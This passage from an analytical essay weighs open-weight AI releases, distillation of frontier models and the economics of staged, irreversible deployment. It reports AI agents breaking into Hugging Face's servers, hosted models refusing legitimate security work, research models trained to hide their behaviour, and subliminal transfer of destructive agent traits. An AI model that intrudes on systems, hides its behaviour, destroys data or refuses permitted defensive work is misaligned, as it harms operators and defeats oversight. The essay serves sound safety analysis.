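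The chairmen compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen expect that removing the AI models, once they are established, would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

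That may be too pessimistic for many companies. Replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending crews up towers, whereas a company that uses a model through standard software can sometimes switch to another in days. Switching takes longer if the company has fine-tuned the model and built other products around it. The chairmen's point that much of the use is hard to track is more convincing, because a company can't remove a model if it doesn't know that one of its suppliers is running it.

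The companies can at least end their dependence by deleting their own copies, though doing so has drawbacks. They also have a good reason to like open weights. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company that hosts a model itself can be sure of keeping the same version. It therefore never has to face an unwanted change of model, as GPT-4o's users did.

### The case for publishing anyway

Open weights let outsiders do research that a hosted model doesn't allow. Some studies of how models work need access to the weights, and so do experiments that retrain a model to test whether unlearning really removed anything. Casper and colleagues credit the publication of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Published weights also help smaller companies compete by letting them build on models they couldn't afford to train.

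Privacy is another advantage. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. It loses that advantage if it pays another company to run the model, as Notion did with Fireworks.

The best recent argument for open weights comes from Hugging Face's response when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's security team first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" because of their safeguards. Analysing an attack means handling the attacker's code, and the models evidently could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2.

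This is only one case, and companies like Anthropic could avoid a repeat by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But a team would have to be vetted before an attack, and many small organisations never will be. An open model is available to everyone at once, including attackers.

Critics accept most of these benefits but object that nobody can reverse a mistake. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button". They add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because capabilities are still rising and nobody systematically checks whether a release has passed a dangerous threshold.

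Some developers agree at least in part. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for both Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has an interest in publishing models, yet they recommend suspending a release if the risks are unacceptable. They describe how Z.ai, citing possible misuse, first gave its next model, GLM-5.3, to vetted security partners, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai could have stopped or gone back at any stage before it published the weights.

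The framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. That omission seems questionable after the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had published the weights of the research model behind most of the damage, it could not have shut the model down.

### What does a release add?

Much of the debate turns on "marginal risk", which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Write $R$ for the total risk to society. The marginal risk is

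$$\Delta = R_{\text{with the release}} - R_{\text{without it}}.$$

A model may explain how to do something dangerous and still have a marginal risk near zero if a library book and three downloadable models explain it just as well.

OpenAI applied this test before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with closed models and with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave this comparison extra weight because it could do so little after release. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than the open models on some biology tests but worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The paper also notes that the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models in this way, which made the comparison cautious,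 since those models might have improved as well.

Closed models are a poor baseline for judging what an open release adds. OpenAI can withdraw o3 or tighten its safeguards, but gpt-oss will remain available as it is. An open release that adds nothing to what people can do today may therefore add a good deal once the hosted model is gone.

The test can also pass a long series of releases that together raise the risk substantially. Suppose each new open model adds 5 percent to the existing risk, and everyone agrees that 5 percent is tolerable. After 20 releases, the risk is $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, times its starting level, although every release passed. Because developers can't recall their models, each release permanently raises the baseline against which people judge the next one.

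A developer may have reason to delay a release even if a competitor will publish something similar within months. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger of a capability depends on how well society can withstand it, so the same weights may do less damage next year if defenders have used the time to fix their software. They also recommend that developers periodically review how far the risks have accumulated. A simple way to do that would be to compare each release with the models available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with its latest rivals.

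## Can a capability outlast the model through distillation?

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). It works on hosted models too, so a competitor can reproduce some of a model's abilities even if the developer keeps the weights perfectly secure.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants a better programming model. It writes a few hundred thousand programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and collects the replies. It runs the code in each reply and discards the replies whose code fails. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, just as language models learn from any other text.

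The student learns more from each reply if it can see the teacher's probabilities as well as the text. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "the capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 95 percent and Sydney 4 percent, which also tells the student that Sydney is a more sensible mistake than Tuesday. In the classic method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all these probabilities. The standard loss for one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

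$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

Outsiders usually get only text from a developer's paid interface, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. The student then sees the one token $y$ that the teacher happened to write, and its loss is $-\log q(y)$. Averaged over everything the teacher might have written, this comes to

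$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q(y)\right] = D(p \,\|\, q) + H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ measures the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student can't change. So text alone leads the student towards the same target, but it needs many more examples to get there.

Developers of reasoning models often hide the steps that lead to an answer, partly to make distillation harder. Distillers have responded by prompting the model to write out a plausible line of reasoning for a finished answer. They can also use the model to score the answers of the weaker model they are training.

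### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

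The American think tank SCSP reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. All these counts are Anthropic's own, and the accused companies are its competitors.

On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They were more careful about the state's role, writing only that the campaigns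 ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The statement, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't mention the fake accounts. The charge of double standards has some merit, since leading American developers distil their own models, and prominent ones have built products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building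 on each other's models* (2026) describes. But Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what it says the laboratories did.

### How much did the copying help?

If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. That is too little text to build a leading model from scratch. Distillation mostly helps later, when a developer takes a model with broad knowledge and trains it to reason, write software or work as an agent.

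The researcher Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that datasets of worked examples for this stage have held roughly a million prompts. By that standard, MiniMax collected plenty, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have been enough for little more than an experiment. Lambert argues that the examples only get a model started. Most of the work comes afterwards, in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. As developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, distillation should account for less of the final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and researchers who publish their training recipes have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers.

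In contrast, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone, and that copying lets its laboratories avoid much of the cost of research. The advisory adds that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. But Just Security also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model, and SCSP warns that test scores can't separate copied progress from a laboratory's own.

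One way to find out would be to cut off distillation and see how the models that relied on it fare. American companies have been trying to do that, and by December their lead over Chinese models looked wider. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a widely used index and ranked twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But the index had switched to harder tests in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old ones. Chinese laboratories are also short of chips. The wider gap fits the view that distillation mattered a lot, but it would probably look much the same if distillation had mattered only a little.

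Lambert's account seems closer to the truth, because it fits how developers train these models. Distillation probably saves a laboratory months on particular skills, especially ones it has never worked on before. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing this shortcut would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories that have less data of their own.

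### What the copy keeps and what it loses

A student model mainly learns what the distiller asked about. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained three small models on larger models' answers to science questions. Nearly all the students improved on the exam that supplied many of the questions, including in subjects they had not trained on. Most students' scores hardly changed on a different science test and a test of following instructions.

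Safeguards are less likely to survive distillation. A distiller who collects answers about programming will see few refusals, so the student model has little chance to learn them. Distillation also doesn't copy the separate filters that often run on the developer's servers. Anthropic therefore expects distilled models to lack its protections. It has a commercial interest in that warning, but experiments also support it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks even weakened refusals that student models had already learned.

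Some safety traits improve, though. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. In one test that tried to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 50 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the ordinary models. But the distilled models also agreed with stereotypes more often, and they refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models refused 0.5 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that the teacher's test results hold for the student.

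Tang and Yen found that a student can also pick up its teacher's attitude to risk. They made two versions of one teacher, one that would risk injuring people to meet a business target and one that would avoid that risk. They trained each student on one version's correct answers to the same set of science questions, none of which involved a harmful request, and then gave the students business decisions that carried a risk to people. A student from a different model family, IBM's Granite, avoided the harmful option 52 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28 percent after learning from the reckless one. With a second pair of teachers, from Mistral, the effect was weaker and almost disappeared in Granite.

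### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger result, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats much more often than it had before training.

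The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the loss is half the squared difference, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether the step leads towards the teacher, take its product with $\Delta$:

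$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, $\Delta$ no longer points from the student to the teacher and the argument fails. Even with a shared start, we can't use the calculation to predict how much of a given trait the student will acquire.

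Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, but they still worry that someone could use it to plant hidden traits through training data. The effect depended on LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt it was trained on, and in 13 percent without it.

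A trait that disappears from a model's answers may still be present in the model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started with teacher models that had a preference for owls and built chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on numbers generated by the previous model in the chain. The first students mentioned owls in 56 percent of their answers to questions about animals, and the tenth in 21 percent. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the original teachers' direction. When the researchers added a tenth student's shift to an untouched copy of the base model, that copy began to mention owls too. They had chosen two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' replies passed the numbers-only filter, so other chains might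 lose the trait sooner.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether distillation can pass on a harmful trait. They trained an agent to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. They then had it carry out harmless tasks, removed every record that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained student models on the rest. In a simulated system where the students' commands took effect, 34 percent of their sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6 percent for the model without this training. Results in a related test varied widely between training runs, and all the training used LoRA.

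A withdrawn model's faults are therefore most likely to pass to its developer's other models, because a company often builds several models from one base and trains the smaller ones on the larger one's answers. When OpenAI stopped its research model in July 2026, it was right to stop the models derived from it too. A competitor's student model usually has a different base, so lists of numbers would probably pass on very little. Ordinary answers can pass on more, as happened with the Granite students.

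Cleaning the data helps only partly. The two teachers in Tang and Yen's study would have chosen different words at only about 2 percent of positions. Leaving those positions out of training removed 64 percent of the difference between the Granite students and 28 percent of it in another model. But finding those positions takes a second version of the teacher without the fault, so the developer has to know what the fault is. Neither rewriting the answers with another model nor further safety training removed the effect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can also pass between models without any copied text, through the scores one model gives as an examiner.

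Distillation can also help investigators find out what a model hides. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) distilled models that researchers had trained to hide a fact about their own behaviour. The students disclosed the behaviour significantly more often than their teachers did, probably because they had learned the fact better than they had learned to hide it.

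### Knowledge that nobody can withdraw

A rival may learn something useful from a model without querying it. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company hid most of the reasoning and published few details of the training, but it revealed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason this way and that o1's answers improved when it spent longer reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the preview.

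Knowing which method works saves a laboratory most of the search. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to make a model reason, only one works, and each costs $50 million to try. The first laboratory needs 5.5 attempts on average, which cost $275 million. A second laboratory that knows which one worked pays $50 million, and even a hint that rules out half the options cuts its expected cost to $150 million.

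DeepSeek may also have used OpenAI's answers. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had. DeepSeek's paper describes an early version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers, without worked examples to imitate. Both accounts could be true, because a laboratory can train partly on a rival's answers and work out the rest itself. DeepSeek then published its method and R1's weights, so later laboratories needed neither OpenAI's answers nor its hints, and withdrawing o1 that week would not have affected them.

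The lag has not changed much since then. Just Security puts it at about seven months on average since 2023. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of four months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. On these estimates, withdrawing a model with a new kind of ability would gain its developer only four to nine months.

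That pace might not continue if the leaders stopped. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most important new methods, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power. A leader that pauses stops producing discoveries for others to reproduce. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore want forecasters to estimate what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China's progress from its own chips, researchers and data would continue, but its progress from distilling new American models would stop.

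### What closing access stops

When a developer closes access to a model, distillers can no longer query it on tasks their student model still fails, or use it to grade the student's attempts. But they keep the answers they have already saved, and can train any number of further models on them.

A developer would have to act very quickly to prevent that. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, so it could have collected a million answers in less than two days. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was in service for about five days, long enough for more than three million exchanges at the same rate. Writing good prompts takes longer than collecting the answers, but a rival can prepare them before the model comes out.

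Developers can also try to stop distillers while the model is still in service. Anthropic bans accounts that show suspicious patterns, but the distillers have replaced banned accounts within hours. The US agencies suggest quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which would spoil the data before anyone trained on it. The Next Web objects that honest customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing why.

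Once a student model's weights are public, other developers can use it as a teacher. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its own model, Inkling. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, some of Claude's habits may have reached Inkling through Kimi, and closing every Anthropic account would not remove them from either model.

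## Does staged escalation still make sense when a step cannot be undone?

Staged escalation lets people learn from one step before they take the next, limits how much damage a bad step can do, and leaves them a way to retreat. An irreversible step removes the way to retreat, but people may still be able to learn from it and limit the damage.

Staged escalation still helped in the trials of the gene-editing therapy nex-z, because only the people treated were injured and what doctors learned from those injuries protected later patients. A small first step doesn't limit the damage from a self-sustaining gene drive or published model weights, because a small release can grow into a full one. A developer can still limit how capable a published model is, as OpenAI did when it released the weakest version of GPT-2 first.

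Learning is the hardest of the three to lose, but it helps only if there is still something to decide. A developer that has already published its strongest model may learn a great deal about it and have no use for the knowledge. How much is it worth to learn about a step's effects before taking it, if it cannot be undone?

### Option value

Economists studied this question in the 1970s, using the example of building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year both found that the chance to learn more is a reason to hold back from an irreversible step.

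Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. If the owner develops the land in period one, it stays developed. If the owner leaves it wild, there is a second chance to decide in period two, and by then the owner knows what each choice is worth. Write $W$ for the period-two value of wild land and $D$ for that of developed land. An owner who will know both before choosing can expect $E[\max(W, D)]$, the average of whichever turns out better. An owner who has to choose on averages alone can expect only the better average. The difference is the option value:

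$$E[\max(W, D)] - \max(E[W], E[D]) \ge 0.$$

The value of the information can't be negative, because the owner could always ignore it. Cost-benefit studies that replace uncertain values with their averages leave this value out, so they favour development too much. Fisher admits having done this too.

Keeping options open has value, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that immediate development can still be the right choice if its benefits are large enough. Economists have also found exceptions to the case for holding back when people can choose the size of the step, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case applies more widely than most of them had thought.

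Few people have measured option value, and their results differ a lot. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. To commit at once instead of learning more and deciding a year later, they wanted a discount of over 75 percent of what they would pay on average. But in a study of forests in Costa Rica, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. A developer with only a vague idea of how much harm its model could do should probably improve that estimate before trying to measure option value.

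### One release over two periods

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that the model is harmful, in which case it also does damage worth 60 in each period it is in use. After the first period, the developer may know whether the model is harmful.

The release is worth $10 - 0.2 \times 60 = -2$ on average in period one. If the developer can withdraw the model, it does so after a bad result and keeps it in service after a good one, so period two is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and releasing now is worth 6 in total. If the developer can't withdraw the model, period two is also worth $-2$, and the total is $-4$.

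The value of waiting depends on how the developer can learn whether the model is safe. If testing can show this, the developer gains nothing in period one and releases the model in period two only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 8. If only a release can show it, the developer learns nothing by waiting. A release in period two would still be worth $-2$, so the developer does better never to release, and waiting is worth 0.

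| | Testing reveals the truth | Only release reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the model | Wait (8, against 6 for releasing now) | Release now (6, against 0 for waiting) |
| The developer cannot withdraw it | Wait (8, against −4) | Never release (0, against −4) |

In this example, the developer should wait whenever testing works, whether or not it can withdraw the model. If testing doesn't work, the decision to release the model at all should depend on whether the developer can withdraw it.

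With larger benefits, irreversibility can also affect whether the developer should wait for the tests. Releasing now is better than waiting if the benefit exceeds 12 per period when the developer can withdraw the model, or 20 when it can't. At a benefit of 15, releasing irreversibly now is worth 6 on average, while waiting for the tests is worth 12.

### If the danger shows itself in time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that might turn out to be harmful. Their model economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. It then does damage in every sector that uses it, and does more damage the more capable it has become.

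After a disaster, every sector that has adopted the new technology would like to return to the old one, but each has a fixed chance of being permanently stuck with the new technology and its damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

A sector should adopt the new technology once

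$$G > \mu\,\lambda\,\eta\,L.$$

Here $G$ is the extra output the sector gains this year, $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if one is coming. $\eta$ is the probability that the sector gets stuck, and $L$ is its total loss if it does.

If every sector could switch back immediately, $\eta$ would be zero, and all sectors should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. In this model, irreversibility is the reason to adopt the technology in stages. The sectors with the least to lose adopt first, and the others follow as $\mu$ falls with each year that passes without a disaster.

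Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a one-in-two chance of getting stuck with the new technology. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the same formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years before it starts adopting the technology. ChatGPT, by comparison, had 100 million users two months after its launch.

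If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The safest sectors can start sooner, after about 9 years, because the gains grow faster. But the potential damage also grows faster, so the most dangerous sectors have to wait longer. With fast growth, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. This result depends on the damage being larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

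Private firms would adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt in the wrong order, since spreading disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and keeping the rest out until a set date.

Staging in this model limits the damage but produces no knowledge, because the number of sectors using the technology doesn't affect whether or when the disaster happens. Acemoglu and Lensman adopted this assumption for simplicity, and they defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

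### If only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaced that assumption with a model in which a planner chooses what share of possible adoption to allow in period one. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before period two equals that share. Full adoption is certain to reveal the harm, half adoption has a 50% chance of revealing it, and zero adoption reveals nothing.

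If the planner can reverse the adoption, a partial step is never best. The planner should either allow everything at once, to learn as much as possible, or allow nothing. With the benefits and damage from the earlier example, and a probability $\mu$ that the model is harmful, a full release is worth

$$(10 - 60\mu) + 10(1-\mu) = 20 - 70\mu,$$

which is positive as long as $\mu$ is below 29 percent. If there were nothing to learn, the limit would be 17 percent. The chance to learn and then withdraw therefore justifies releases with a risk between 17 and 29 percent, and the model in the example, at 20 percent, is one of them.

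If the planner can't reverse the adoption, a larger first step reveals more but also leaves more people stuck with a harmful technology. With the same numbers, full release is best up to a risk of about 9 percent, and no release is best above about 19 percent. In between, the planner should take a partial step. At 15 percent, for instance, the best first step is to release the model to 57 percent of its possible users and then, if no harm appears, to the rest. (These limits follow from the payoffs in Gans's conference draft. The formulas printed there would put the upper limits at 40 percent for a reversible release and 23 percent for an irreversible one, but at those levels a release loses on average.)

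For Gans, how fast to adopt a technology depends partly on whether adoption can be reversed. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning by use slows down a planner who would otherwise release the technology to everyone, and it can persuade a mildly pessimistic planner to try it on a limited scale. When adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning favours going faster. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people can find the harms while they can still limit them.

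In both models, the harm is proportional to how much of the technology people have adopted, and irreversibility is a reason for caution. The models differ on whether people have to use the technology to learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that question for later work.

Environmental economists had the same argument in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann granted that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil under the seabed. But biologists can learn whether the plants in a forest have medical uses without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest case was more typical when the main uncertainty is about environmental harm.

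AI can cause both kinds of harm. A developer can test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. Gans accepts that laboratory tests can find such direct effects, but doubts that they can show how people will change their behaviour. For example, a chatbot may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, or a social media algorithm may look harmless at first and affect people's behaviour later.

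This suggests using each model for different harms. Letting some schools try a hosted chatbot is a sensible way to find out how it affects students, but it would not be sensible to publish an AI model to find out whether it helps terrorists, because the evidence would be an attack. In Gans's model, the planner learns by accepting one period's damage, which is reasonable only if society can bear that damage.

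### Waiting can be irreversible too

One objection to waiting is that it can't be undone either. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If a model would have helped to find a cure a year earlier, releasing it later doesn't bring back the patients who died during that year. The OECD chapter similarly notes that governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, but also can't easily undo the warming that happens while they wait for better science.

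The two-period example already includes the benefits lost by delay, so a large enough benefit justifies releasing the model at once. Irreversibility raises the benefit needed from 12 to 20, so a developer who wants to publish without waiting for tests needs to show that the model will do a great deal of good soon. That may be true for some medical uses, but it is less plausible for a model that is only slightly better than one people can already download.

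A developer that waits may also lose its chance to benefit. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that people who wait sometimes miss a key window of opportunity. Suppose there is a probability $w$ that a rival takes the market during period one, permanently ending the developer's benefits. Waiting for the tests is then worth $8(1-w)$. If the developer can withdraw its model, releasing now is worth 6, so it should release now once $w$ exceeds 25 percent. If it can't withdraw the model, releasing now is worth $-4$, and waiting is better however large $w$ is.

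Fear of losing a race can therefore be a reason to hurry a release that was worth making anyway, but it can't justify one that does more harm than good on average. Losing the race may also matter only to the developer, since the rival's model could serve the public just as well.

There is an exception if the rival is about to publish something equally dangerous, because the public then faces the harm either way and holding back adds little safety. This marginal-risk argument can be correct. But two developers can each cite the other's plans to justify publishing, and both may then release a model that neither would have released alone.

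### Small steps that teach nothing

A harder objection for staged escalation is that a small step may reveal nothing about a larger one. The two-period example can show how much this matters. Suppose the developer releases its model irreversibly to 5 percent of the possible users, and any harm stays among them. If this small release is certain to reveal the truth, the whole plan is worth 7.4, almost as much as the 8 from testing without any release. If it reveals a harmful model only with probability $r$, and the developer releases to everyone when nothing goes wrong, the plan is worth

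$$9.5r - 2.1.$$

A 5 percent release is worth making only if $r$, the chance that it reveals the harm, is above 22 percent. In Gans's model that chance is 5 percent, so the release wouldn't be worth making. Staging works with irreversible steps if learning is fast at the start, so that a small step's chance of revealing the harm is far greater than its share of the full release.

Economists have made different assumptions about how much a small irreversible step reveals. A. Myrick Freeman supposed that any development, however small, reveals everything. If so, people who shouldn't develop everything at once should take the smallest step they can. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right policy depends on how the information grows with the size of the step. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (2010), Attanasi and Montesano assumed that the chance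 of learning rises steadily with the size of the step. They give the example that felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out when the forest is gone. They found that partial development is often best when people can learn by acting, whereas when they can learn only by waiting, the best choice is to develop everything or nothing.

Staging works worst when a danger appears only above some threshold. Below the threshold, $r$ is zero and a quiet result is no evidence about the danger. GPT-2's uneventful release provides almost no evidence about the risks of a model that can break into computer networks. Releasing such a model to a few people would not provide much better evidence if the danger came from many copies working together.

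Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption plan has the same weakness. They let the probability of a disaster fall with each year that passes without one, even though the technology keeps improving. If the danger begins at a certain level of capability, safe years before that level shouldn't reassure anyone. Society would then speed up adoption because of the technology's good record, just as the technology approached the dangerous level.

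The objection is much weaker if something measurable changes before the danger begins. In a reactor below criticality with a small neutron source, the neutron count settles at a level roughly proportional to $1/(1-k)$, where $k$ is the multiplication factor. The count rises more steeply as $k$ approaches 1, so the crew can use counts from uneventful steps to estimate where criticality lies before reaching it.

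AI developers can do a rougher version of this by testing directly for dangerous abilities. If each new model gets somewhat further through a simulated break-in, the developer learns from every step, even though no model has harmed anyone. But nobody has a formula like $1/(1-k)$ relating test scores to harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) finds much the same condition for companies that adopt AI, where a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

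### Putting the irreversible step last

A staged plan can still include an irreversible step if the harm stays confined, the results reveal enough about the next step, and they arrive before that step begins. Nex-z met the first two conditions but only partly met the third, because dosing continued during the weeks before the liver injury in the patient who died became known.

Published weights fail the first condition, so there is no point in publishing them to a few people and watching. A developer can still take all the reversible steps before publishing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a new algorithm can go straight to release or should undergo a limited trial, then uses the trial results to choose between public release and withdrawal. For an open model, hosted access can serve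 as the trial, and the developer publishes the weights only if the trial goes well. Z.ai followed roughly this order with GLM-5.3.

In the two-period example, a hosted trial that reveals the whole truth raises the value of a release from $-4$ to 6. A real trial will reveal less, because the developer can't test every modification that strangers with the weights will think of over several years.

The developer has to accept all the risk that remains after the trial when it publishes, because nothing it learns afterwards can change the decision. With the example's numbers, publishing is worthwhile only if the remaining chance of harm is below one in six. That limit falls as the possible damage grows. If the damage were 600 a period instead of 60, the limit would be one in 60.

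## How large should a step be, and how much safety margin does it need?

A developer that raises capability in steps has to stop short of the level it believes dangerous. It tests its models only at intervals, so its knowledge of their capability is always slightly out of date. If a test goes badly, people need time to interpret the result and act on it, and training usually continues in the meantime. The safety margin therefore has to cover the capability gained between tests and while people respond, plus any error in the tests.

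### The margin that delay requires

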